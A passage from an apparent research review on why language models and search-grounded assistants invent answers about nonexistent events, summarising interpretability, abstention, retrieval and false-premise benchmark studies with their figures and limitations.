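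When Ferrando and colleagues then added a multiple of the "unknown" direction to x, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The same change could also make it decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, instead of declining to answer. The additions were large, around twice the size of x, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

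They also found a likely way for the signal to affect the answer. In models of this type, certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) retrieve facts about an entity from its name. These heads attended less to the name when the entity was unknown, and strengthening the "unknown" direction also reduced their attention, even for known entities. The autoencoders were trained on models without assistant training, so the recognition signal seems to exist before a company teaches its model to abstain, and the model appears to learn to use it during assistant training.

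*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic assistant. An important difference is that this model seems to abstain by default. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features (the counterparts of the directions above), and the model answers only if signs of a familiar subject suppress them.

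Claude did not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When asked which sport he plays, it apologised and gave no sport. For Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered basketball. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named apparently random sports, including chess. Without the chat format, when the model only had to continue a sentence, it gave Batkin's sport as pickleball without any intervention.

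The mechanism can go wrong when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Features for a known answer were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised Karpathy's name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It had declined without this intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study with Lindsey.

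For invented events, this suggests that a well-known name in the question could be dangerous. A question about a strike at Dock Hill might leave the default in place, while one about a false episode in the life of a famous union leader might suppress it. Chen and colleagues' mixtures of real people and invented actions had the highest perplexity of all, but this need not contradict the suggestion, because perplexity measures how predictable the words are, not whether the model recognises a name. A famous name could make a false statement less predictable and also make the assistant more likely to build on it.

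Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their account. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required interventions much stronger than naturally occurring activity. Their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The study therefore provides good evidence that the mechanism operates in these examples, but much weaker evidence that it is the usual cause of invented answers.

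PHANTOMBENCH tested two of the models that Ferrando and colleagues studied, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Both have directions that separate known from unknown entities, yet Gemma gave a date for 28.1% of the invented historical events, six times Llama's rate. Having this signal therefore isn't enough to prevent fabrication. The signal may fail to activate on event names, or it may activate but have too little effect on the answer. Telling which would require examining the model's internal activity while it answers such questions.

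### Filling a gap between real events

The false events discussed so far came from the user, but it is also common for a user to ask for a history and the model to add an episode of its own. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) creates a controlled version of this for a different purpose, to find out whether a model's guesses could help historians think about people whom archives have neglected. It uses 156 such people from a largely unpublished collection of Black writing.

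Sui and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to compile a timeline of dated, one-sentence events for each person from the documents. Specialists checked 30 timelines and judged 98.3% of the event summaries correct. The researchers then hid one event at a time, gave a model the rest of the timeline and the date range of the gap, and asked for the missing sentence. To limit the role of memory, they excluded documents that overlapped heavily with the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and people whose names appeared in that data at least 100 times.

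A second program scored each sentence for similarity to the hidden event, and a score above a fixed threshold counted as correct. With the basic prompt, GPT-5-chat was correct 51.0% of the time, GPT-4o 42.6% and the largest OLMo 2 model 44.9%. The best result, 59.7%, came from GPT-5-chat with a more creative prompt and a hint about the type of event.

Models did best on a person's jobs and positions (44.8% on average) and worst on opinions and changes of mind (24.9%). They also did better on the start of a person's life than on the end. This makes sense if a model guesses what usually happens at that point in a biography, because the guess can be broadly right even when the model has no record of the event.

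The scoring is probably lenient for someone who wants an accurate history. The similarity program gives more weight to storyline than to topic, so a sentence might pass with the right kind of appointment in the wrong town. Sui and colleagues set the threshold to match one history student's judgements. But some of the sentences scored as wrong may describe real events, since the specialists thought a third of the timelines lacked some of the person's most significant events. Still, given the basic prompt, the surrounding events and the approximate date, even the best model produced something unlike the recorded event about half the time.

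Reducing the randomness in a model's word choice would not have helped, because the main results already used none. Adding a little changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Switching models often would not have helped either, because 59.1% of events were missed by ten or more models.

This experiment suggests that an inserted event would fit the dates on either side and resemble what people in that position tended to do, which would make it harder to spot than an obviously impossible event. It can't show how often models insert events unprompted, because the instructions told them to fill the gap and some of the prompts encouraged invention.

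### How often current models guess

The models in these experiments are mostly small, old or both. The closest large test of the models people use in late 2026 covers real facts. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a set of difficult questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. It deducts a point for a wrong answer but nothing for declining to answer, to counter the usual incentive to guess.

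When the firm introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Some have improved a great deal since. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of guessing:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of those it didn't answer correctly. In October 2026 it was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), both at maximum effort.

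The firm's net score appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 and 50% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly, so the 50% does not mean that half its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 implies about 59% correct and 5% wrong. By these estimates, Opus recalled more but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

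A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a high hallucination rate and still make few errors. If a model answered 90 questions in 100 correctly, got six wrong and declined four, its hallucination rate would be 60%, because six of the ten questions it didn't answer correctly got wrong answers. For someone asking about an event that never happened, the rate is more relevant than the total number of errors, because there is no correct date for the model to know.

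In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. In October, it removed the questions that had become too easy, so the later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse again.

If the link Jung and Gonen found between rare and invented things holds for current models, Gemini 4 Argon should give dates for far fewer invented strikes than GPT-6.2 Astra. AA-Omniscience can't confirm this prediction because all its questions have correct answers. A low rate also wouldn't show that a model questions false premises.

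## Experiments in which the answer is missing from the sources

When search fails to find the answer, a search-grounded assistant usually still receives documents. Several experiments recreate this situation by giving a model a real question and documents that don't contain the answer, then recording whether it declines or answers anyway.

### Eighteen questions that the document store couldn't answer

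Do Rosario and colleagues created their version of this test by accident. They collected one web page for each of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, then found that 18 of the pages did not contain the answer. They kept the 18 affected questions as canary questions. No page in the store answers them, so any answer must come from elsewhere.

Researchers loaded the same pages into three commercial products and asked every question three times. Three models from different companies graded the answers without being shown which product had produced them. All three gave the same grade to 98.9% of the answers.

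| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Correct when it answered (all questions) | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Declined (all questions) | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Canary trials answered | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 9 of 54 (16.7%) |
| Wrong canary answers | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Score with a penalty of 4 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |

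Accuracy barely separates the three products, but Gemini answered almost every canary question and the other two declined most of them.

Many of the canary answers were right, presumably because the model had learned the fact in training. Gemini gave 20 wrong answers, or 37% of its canary trials, compared with 2.4% of trials on the 982 questions that the store could answer. OpenAI's product gave a wrong answer in 11% of canary trials and CustomGPT.ai's in 6%.

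The penalty score deducts four points for a wrong answer, and it also counts every canary answer as wrong, even a true one. OpenAI's product answered 94.8% of all questions correctly and declined 3.3%, which leaves 1.9% wrong:

0.948 − 4 × 0.019 = 0.872

Six of its canary answers were correct. Each of them changes from +1 to −4, a loss of five points, spread over 3,000 trials:

0.872 − 5 × 6/3,000 = 0.862

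Gemini gave 33 correct canary answers, and the same adjustment lowers its score from 0.848 to 0.793. This is a reasonable way to score how closely a model sticks to a document store, but it doesn't measure how often a product states something false.

Of Gemini's 90 wrong answers, 70 were to questions whose page was in the store rather than to canaries, and all 70 came with retrieved passages. So did 98% of CustomGPT.ai's 64 wrong answers to such questions. A rule that makes an assistant decline after an empty search would have prevented almost none of these errors.

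Do Rosario and colleagues think CustomGPT.ai's product already follows such a rule, because it returned no citations in 89% of the cases where it declined a question that the store could answer. But an answer that amounts to "I don't know" has little to cite, so the missing citations could be a result of declining rather than its cause.

The study also used only 18 questions, and asking each one three times adds less information than 54 separate questions would. The gap between Gemini and the other two products is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai comes from a single question. The researchers work at CustomGPT.ai, which is less of a worry than it might be because they published their logs and their own product has the lowest penalty score of the three.

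The instructions also differed. OpenAI's and Gemini's products received a message with instructions to rely on the store and guidance on how to decline. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a message, yet its product declined most often. Gemini answered 53 of 54 canary trials even though its instructions covered exactly this case. The researchers switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise used the lowest setting. They used Google's Flash model because their access to the larger Pro was limited. OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations of their models.

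### Passages that are relevant but not enough

The canary result doesn't show what the retrieved passages contained. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer them. They call passages sufficient if a plausible answer follows from them, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

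In a later summary, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), two of the researchers give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on what causes the error is relevant but insufficient, whereas one that names CERN is sufficient. Robert Cailliau, who helped to develop the web at CERN, has called the room 404 story a myth. The definition doesn't require a passage to be true, so the one naming CERN still counts as sufficient, as would a spoof article about a strike.

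Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled whether the passages for about 1,450 questions from three test sets were sufficient to answer them. It had matched human labels on 93% of a 115-question sample. When the passages were insufficient, the stronger models still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to facts the models had learned in training. Some questions could also be answered by guessing, and some passages supplied the one fact a model lacked for a multi-step answer.

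Memory helped much less on the 115 questions that people had labelled by hand. For 52 of them the passages were insufficient, with these results:

| Insufficient passages, human labels | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
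| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

This small set is probably the better guide to fabricated events, because the models' memory contributed little. All five models declined to answer at least half the time, but when Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered, they were wrong about four times in five. With sufficient passages, Claude was wrong on only 3.2% of questions.

Joren and colleagues also argue that passages make models less likely to decline questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that drop may be appropriate. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, and declining those without a search often makes sense.

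Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1% when given passages with too little information to answer. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers all the questions in a set and the second covers only those for which retrieval had failed, which may be harder.

In the canary study, passages may have had the opposite effect. GPT-5.4 attempted 84% of the 1,000 questions with no store, but only 22% of the canary questions when it had a store that lacked the answer. The questions and instructions differed, so this isn't a clean comparison either, but passages evidently don't make every model more willing to guess.

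The models in *Sufficient Context* date from 2024. The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026). They gave a model the same question twice, once with passages that contained the answer and once with the key information altered so that the passages no longer did. The model was supposed to answer only from the passages, and to say that it didn't know if they lacked the answer. They tested 27 open models, 12 of them both with and without a reasoning mode.

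When the key information was missing, the models still answered 12% to 85% of the questions, depending on the model. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 23%. Olmo 3 7B had the lowest rate, but it also declined 48% of the questions whose passages did contain the answer, so it seems to have been reluctant to answer in general and not especially good at detecting missing information.

Turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsupported answers in 10 of the 12 models. In Qwen3.6 27B, the rate rose from 28% to 57%, though in Qwen3.5 9B it fell from 32% to 17%. These results make it doubtful that reasoning would have helped Gemini in the canary study, although nobody has tested this.

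Zhang and colleagues trace only a portion of the unsupported answers to correct facts in memory.

### What one sentence of instruction changes

Models sometimes fill gaps in the sources because they haven't been told not to. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote three-part questions and supplied reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. With no instruction about the gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say so when the material didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

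That is a very large effect for a one-sentence instruction, but it may not carry over to products. Gemini had a similar instruction in the canary study and answered anyway, as did many of the models Zhang and colleagues tested. The pilot has only 30 cases, all written by one author. Its reference material is a short summary of rules, while search results are longer and messier, and a missing answer is harder to notice in them.

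Even with the instruction, both models tended to make the subtler error of overstating the material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "No". When Mohammadi used a more capable model to grade the answers, it found unsupported additions in 17% of the covered parts for Claude and 19% for Llama with the instruction in place. Dates seem vulnerable to this error. A model could easily turn a report that most miners had returned by early March into "the strike ended in early March".

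### A true page about the wrong thing

A true page about a different strike could also lead a model to give a false date for Dock Hill. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of error with 959 multiple-choice questions. For instance, a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 could come with a passage giving the true figure for 1 January 2016. The options included the figure in the passage and "insufficient information".

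The researchers looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly with no passage. The misplaced passage led six open models to switch to the wrong option 29.3% of the time on average. OLMo 2 13B raised that average by switching on 72.8% of questions, while the other five switched on 16% to 26%.

The type of mismatch seems to matter a lot. Passages about a different place misled the models on as few as 7.6% of questions in one group, while passages about a different thing with the same name misled them on 73.6%. The groups came from different sources, so wording may account for part of the difference. But a search for an invented strike tends to bring together two things with similar names.

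Overlooking the mismatch accounted for only some of the models' errors. On a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether each passage applied, and the models correctly said no for 62.4% of the misplaced passages. Within that group, they still chose the wrong option on 20.3% of the questions whose answers they had known beforehand. Jung and Gonen's models similarly gave dates for events whose existence they had denied.

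Adding a passage with the right answer reduced the error rate to 0.9%, but no such passage exists for a fabricated event. Instructing the models to use only applicable passages halved the error rate to 15.1%, mostly because they declined to answer far more often. However, the instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the right passage was the only one supplied.

These models had learned the correct answer but replaced it with a figure for the wrong year or the wrong subject. An invented strike has no correct date, so a model asked about one may well be easier to mislead. However, the multiple-choice format offered the models the wrong date as an option, which a real user wouldn't do.

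False passages are even harder to resist. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models a passage with a wrong name planted in it. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted name, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and only 4.3% gave the correct answer from memory.

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives useful names to several of these failures. A "false positive retrieval" returns something on the right topic that lacks the required information, and in "context overextension" the model draws a conclusion that weak evidence doesn't support. The list doesn't include a search that returns nothing.

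The researchers studied assistants that store notes on past conversations, so their data are weak evidence about web search. In their sample, 97.7% of the answers that should have been "I don't know" originated when the assistant wrote its notes, often because it had recorded something that nobody said. Such an assistant could invent a strike in one conversation and retrieve it as evidence in the next.

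### Does one confirmed fact make a wrong answer more confident?

Search often finds only part of the information needed to answer a question. Suppose someone asks when the strike ended at the pit where a certain union leader first worked. The assistant finds the name of the pit but nothing about a strike there. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) argues that this is worse than finding nothing, because one solid fact makes the model invent the rest more confidently.

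The experiment used 160 questions that each take three steps to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the passages from an ordinary search, plus the correct answers to none, one, two or all three steps. Lathkar estimated the model's confidence from its wording by counting hedging phrases and specific names.

Lathkar divided the questions into 99 on which a more elaborate search system had given a better answer and 61 on which it hadn't. The score, which rose from 0.613 to 0.656, is the probability that a question picked at random from the first group received a more confident-sounding answer than one picked at random from the second. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence was unrelated to the grouping, and a higher score means that the model tended to sound surer on the questions where its ordinary search had done worse. Lathkar calls the score a "confident-wrong-answer rate", but it doesn't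 measure how often answers were wrong. Because the groups stayed fixed throughout, it also doesn't show whether an added fact made a particular answer right or wrong.

| Confirmed facts supplied | With passages | Without passages | With passages, second measure of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.589 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.492 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.551 |

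One fact raised the score by 0.043 with passages and lowered it by 0.060 without them. Lathkar concludes that the effect requires both the fact and the passages, because the passages falsely appear to support the invented steps.

The increase of 0.043, from 0.613 to 0.656, is small. With groups of this size, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.045 by a standard approximation, which is about as large as the increase. Lathkar's significance tests compare each score with 0.5, not with the other score. Using the same questions in both conditions should make the estimate of the difference somewhat more precise, but the difference would still need its own test.

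The increase also depends on the confidence measure, the number of steps in the question, and the model. A second measure of confidence, applied to the same answers, shows a decrease. Questions with two or four steps show no increase after one fact, and neither does Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows an increase on the second measure but not on the first. Lathkar proposes a law that the score peaks once a third of the steps, rounded down, have been confirmed. For four-step questions, the law predicts a peak after one fact, but the score fell from 0.672 to 0.649.

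Another of Lathkar's results complicates the idea that passages make a model sound more confident. On the same type of question, the estimated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much lower with passages than without, at 0.61 compared with 0.88 for the first group. Anchored confabulation is plausible and would matter a good deal for assistants that search in several rounds, but this experiment only weakly supports it.

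### When memory happens to be right

Nearly all the questions in these experiments concern real facts. Across the three products in the canary study, 45 of the 74 canary answers were correct. A user would have welcomed most of them, even though they broke the instruction to rely on the store. When the event is fabricated, the model's memory can't supply the facts that the sources lack.

A product that answers 98% of canary questions might supply dates for fewer than 98% of invented strikes. Canary questions are about real subjects, and a familiar name can make a model less likely to decline, as Lindsey and colleagues found with Claude. *Sufficient Context* doesn't show whether the rates differ, because Joren and colleagues left out the FreshQA questions with false premises.

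Gemini failed to give the right answer in 21 of its 54 canary trials, and in 20 of those it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This suggests that lacking the fact rarely made it decline. But the 21 trials come from only about seven repeated questions. The same calculation doesn't work for the other two products, because they declined some canary questions, and nobody knows how many of those they could have answered correctly.

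## Experiments in which the question has no true answer

Unlike the canary questions, a question about the Dock Hill strike has no true answer for a model to remember. Two test sets from 2026 use questions that no document could answer, and both compare the same models with and without search. Most of their published examples of false premises contradict well-known facts, so they are easier to reject than a claim about an obscure strike.

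### The same models with and without search

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, compiled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones come in three kinds. "Answer unknown" questions ask about the future or about unsolved problems. "False premise" questions include "How many eggs do tigers lay?" "Underspecified" questions leave out something necessary, such as whether "Georgia" means the country or the US state. The researchers paired the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar content and length, so that style alone wouldn't reveal which were unanswerable. The question about tiger eggs, for example, has a counterpart about how many cubs a tiger has.

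Nine models answered the questions from memory and then again with a search tool. Each search returned three 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and a model could search up to ten times per question. GPT-4o-mini, one of the nine, judged whether each reply abstained. Both corrections of the false assumption and bare refusals counted as abstentions.

With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. On the subset with false premises, abstention fell from 69.6% to 60.7%.

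Hermes 3 3B, a small open model, alone accounts for more than half of the false-premise drop. It abstained on 83.4% of false premises without search and on 33.7% with search. The last two columns of this table exclude this model.

| Correct abstention | Nine models, no search | Nine models, search | Eight models, no search | Eight models, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
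| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Underspecified | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |
| All | 54.7% | 47.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |

(The three category averages in the first column imply 54.1% overall, slightly below the published 54.7%.)

For the other eight models, search made almost no difference to scores on questions about the unknown. It lowered scores on false premises by just under four points, or about seven of the 192 questions per model. Kimi K2 and the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B did slightly better on false premises with search. The judge disagreed with a human annotator on 16 of 100 replies, so a four-point difference is not very reliable. Search probably does some harm here, but much less than it appears to from the overall averages.

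Individual replies show how the harm can occur. When asked to name two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini replied from memory that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two real lizards, the Australian and Chinese water dragons, and wrote that the lizards might eat the rat. Kimi K2 initially replied that Atlantis has no accepted location, but after one search it gave coordinates in Mauritania.

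A third case is closer to Dock Hill. The question was "Who was playing when the shooting started?", and Llama 3.2 3B at first asked which shooting the user meant. With search, it described a real attack at a nightclub in Columbus, Ohio, in December 2004, during a set by the band Damageplan. If the user had asked about a shooting that never happened, substituting a real attack in this way would have given the invented event a real date and place.

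### More searches, more reasoning and earlier questions

The researchers also varied the number of searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make. As the limit rose from zero to 19, the rate of correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches, so further searches brought no gain in accuracy to offset the drop in abstention. The number of tokens per correct response, including a token amount added for each search, rose from 722 to 9,120.

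More reasoning had a much smaller effect. o4-mini correctly abstained on 46.6% of the questions at its low reasoning setting and 45.4% at its high one, a difference of about seven questions in 594. It scored 49.2% at its default setting in the main experiment, so ordinary variation between runs could easily explain the gap. The cost nearly tripled between the low and high settings.

Live web search lowered abstention a little further, from an average of 50.2% across six models with a recent copy of Wikipedia to 46.5%. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the web's mixture of good and bad pages makes it harder to recognise a question as unanswerable. Abstention was higher, at 50.1%, with a noisy collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia, perhaps because consistently useless results are a sign that there is nothing to find.

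Earlier conversation also mattered, at least for GPT-4o-mini, the model whose results the researchers present. They kept the final question fixed and placed up to eight others before it. Answerable questions beforehand made the model abstain less often on an unanswerable one, while unanswerable questions left its abstention rate about the same or slightly higher. Someone who gets several good answers about mining history and then asks about Dock Hill may therefore be more likely to get a fabricated answer than someone who asks about Dock Hill first.

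### Pages that give a reason to doubt

The largest differences in the study depend on what the search returned. GPT-4o-mini labelled passages as negative evidence if they gave a reason to abstain, for example by stating that something is unknown or that the question is flawed. The researchers then grouped the unanswerable questions by the balance of passages each model had found.

| Passages giving a reason to abstain | Correct abstention, range across six models |
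|---|---|
| None | 16–20% |
| Some, up to half | 36–57% |
| More than half | 72–84% |
| All | 89–99% |

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues describe the first group as having only "positive" evidence, meaning misleading support for an answer. But the only criterion in the labelling instructions was whether a passage gave a reason to abstain, so irrelevant passages probably ended up in that group too.

The table may also exaggerate the effect of the pages. Flaws that many people know about, such as the tiger's eggs, are likely to appear in both Wikipedia and a model's training text, so the model might have abstained on those questions even without the pages. An experiment that supplied different passages for the same question would separate the effect of the pages from that of training. The researchers did try adding negative documents to the collection, a remedy discussed later.

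Even if the effect is as strong as it looks, assistants can rarely benefit from it, because only 13–22% of the passages that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any reason to abstain.

### Why nobody records that a strike did not happen

Databases of facts show the same imbalance. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build such databases, says their design philosophy is to store only positive statements. Editors may add a negative statement when it contradicts a common belief or is otherwise noteworthy. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) attributes this to the vast, perhaps infinite, number of possible negative statements, hardly any of which would interest anyone. For example, a town with one real strike has thousands of dates on which no strike began.

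Most large databases therefore follow the open-world assumption, under which a statement missing from the record counts as unknown. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) contrasts this with the closed-world assumption, under which a missing statement counts as false. The closed-world assumption works well when a list is complete. For example, the list of men's football World Cup finals is complete, so anyone can rule out a final in 1946 without a page that denies it. Probably no list of miners' strikes includes every local walkout, so the absence of Dock Hill from such a list proves much less.

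Denials of a claim usually appear only after someone has made it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a rumour that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Before fact-checkers looked into it, nobody had any reason to write that vaccine production would not kill the sharks. The fact-checkers' article then became the evidence against the rumour.

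The same study examined how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. In 20 cases they found evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49 they relied on knowing where the claim came from, and showed, for example, that its source was satire or that someone had misread a law. In five they rejected the claim because no trusted evidence supported it, and in the remaining case they relied on expert statements. An assistant that searches for Dock Hill can do little except reject the claim for lack of trusted evidence, unless it asks the user where the name came from.

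An assistant may therefore reject a famous hoax more easily than a private mistake. A search can find corrections to a widely shared story about a false battle, but nobody has published corrections about a strike that one user half remembers or that an assistant invented an hour ago.

An assistant could instead treat every assumption it can't verify as false, but then it would reject many true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, gave Gemini 3 Flash true and false assumptions built from database entries and let it search the web. It caught 93.7% of the false ones but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones, barely more than the 74.0% it accepted without any sources.

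The researchers also read 100 real user questions and found a false assumption in about 13%. As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 users each ask a question with one assumption to check, and the rates above hold. The assistant would object to 122 of the 130 false assumptions. It would also object to 206 of the 870 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its objections would be mistaken.

### A flaw inside a longer question

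Users may mention a doubtful event while asking about something else. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) test this in *HopRefusalBench* with 889 unanswerable questions that take two to five steps. They joined known faulty questions of the same three kinds to chains of linked Wikipedia pages, so that the flaw comes at the start, in the middle or at the end. The Dock Hill questions below are illustrations, not part of the test. The union Arthur Scargill led, the National Union of Mineworkers, is real.

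| Position of the flaw | Illustration | Average correct abstention | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Which party did the leader of the Dock Hill strike join? | 16.6% | 8.8–29.6% |
| Middle | Which party did the leader of the Dock Hill strike called by Scargill's union join? | 11.2% | 3.5–31.2% |
| End | When did the Dock Hill strike called by Scargill's union end? | 32.2% | 19.5–55.4% |

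The marking was stricter than in the previous study, because a model had to abstain for the right reason. The models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to eight times, and the researchers gave them no instructions about abstaining. Qwen3.5-397B did best, succeeding on 42.9% of the questions, compared with 26.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.2% for GPT-5.4.

All ten models did best when the flaw came last. Xie, Sun and colleagues think that a plausible continuation draws attention away from an earlier flaw. Length may also contribute, because a question with a flaw in the middle needs at least three steps, and longer questions were generally harder. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained correctly on 38.8% of two-step questions and 13.9% of five-step ones.

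In one published case, GPT-5.4 gave a precise date for an event that never happened. The question asks when the author of the *Principia Mathematica* released his first number-one pop hit. The first step leads to Isaac Newton, but the last step fails because Newton had no pop hits. The model's first search returned enough information to expose the problem. After another 15,248 tokens of searching and reasoning, the model had moved from Newton to the singer Olivia Newton-John, and it answered with the real release date of her song "Magic", 23 May 1980.

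Xie, Sun and colleagues compared runs with and without search and found that, depending on the model, search turned 20.4–67.3% of correct abstentions into failures and 4.2–16.9% of failures into correct abstentions. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because, without search, the models failed more often than they correctly abstained. Qwen3.6-27B abstained correctly on about 306 questions without search. With search, it lost 206 of those and gained 44 others, so its success rate fell from 34.4% to 16.2%. Qwen3.5-397B, the only model to improve, lost about 75 and gained 88.

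Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of these switches could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why nine of the ten models got worse. In one case, the question assumed that the retired American athlete Bo Jackson still plays for a team. Kimi K2.5 pointed out the mistake when it had no search tool. With one, it found that Jackson was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated him as a member of the team, and answered the rest of the question.

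An overturned abstention didn't always become a false answer. Six models used all eight searches without giving an answer on at least a third of the questions. Largely because of this, false answers became less common with search in eight of the ten models. GLM-5.1's rate fell from 74.6% to 35.5%, for example, but it reached no answer on half the questions. The researchers didn't ask for a final reply when a model ran out of searches, whereas a commercial assistant would normally have to say something. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out, and its rate of false answers rose slightly, from 68.8% to 72.7%.

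The main difficulty was often acting on evidence of the flaw, rather than finding it. When models abstained, they gave the right reason 84.7–98.4% of the time. But even when the retrieved pages contained enough evidence to expose the flaw, models kept searching and then gave a false answer in 15.8–42.4% of cases.

The old copy of Wikipedia probably made little difference. When the researchers repeated the test on Qwen3.5-397B with a 2019 copy that matched the pages behind the questions, its score rose only to 44.4%. GLM-5.1, which judged the replies, was also one of the ten models. It agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 86 replies. About one in ten of the questions the researchers checked by hand had a defect.

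A bigger limitation is that they switched off every model's thinking mode, which many people use for difficult questions. Newer models may not do better, either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on less than 3% of questions in *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026). However, those were real questions whose answers the researchers had removed from the search index, and the models often recalled the answers.

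### False premise or unknown answer?

In HopRefusalBench, the type of flaw mattered about as much as its position. On average, models correctly abstained on 30% of questions with false premises, 17% of those with unknown answers and 6% of underspecified ones, and the order was the same for every model. Xie, Sun and colleagues explain that a page can contradict a false premise, but an unknown answer gives the model no comparable signal to stop.

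If they are right, Dock Hill may be in the wrong category. The question has a false premise, but no page contradicts it, so models might abstain about as rarely as they do on unknown answers. Neither test set covers this inference, but it is plausible. Under HopRefusalBench's rules, sparse results and repeated failed searches are not enough evidence to abstain, and an assistant looking for Dock Hill would probably find little else.

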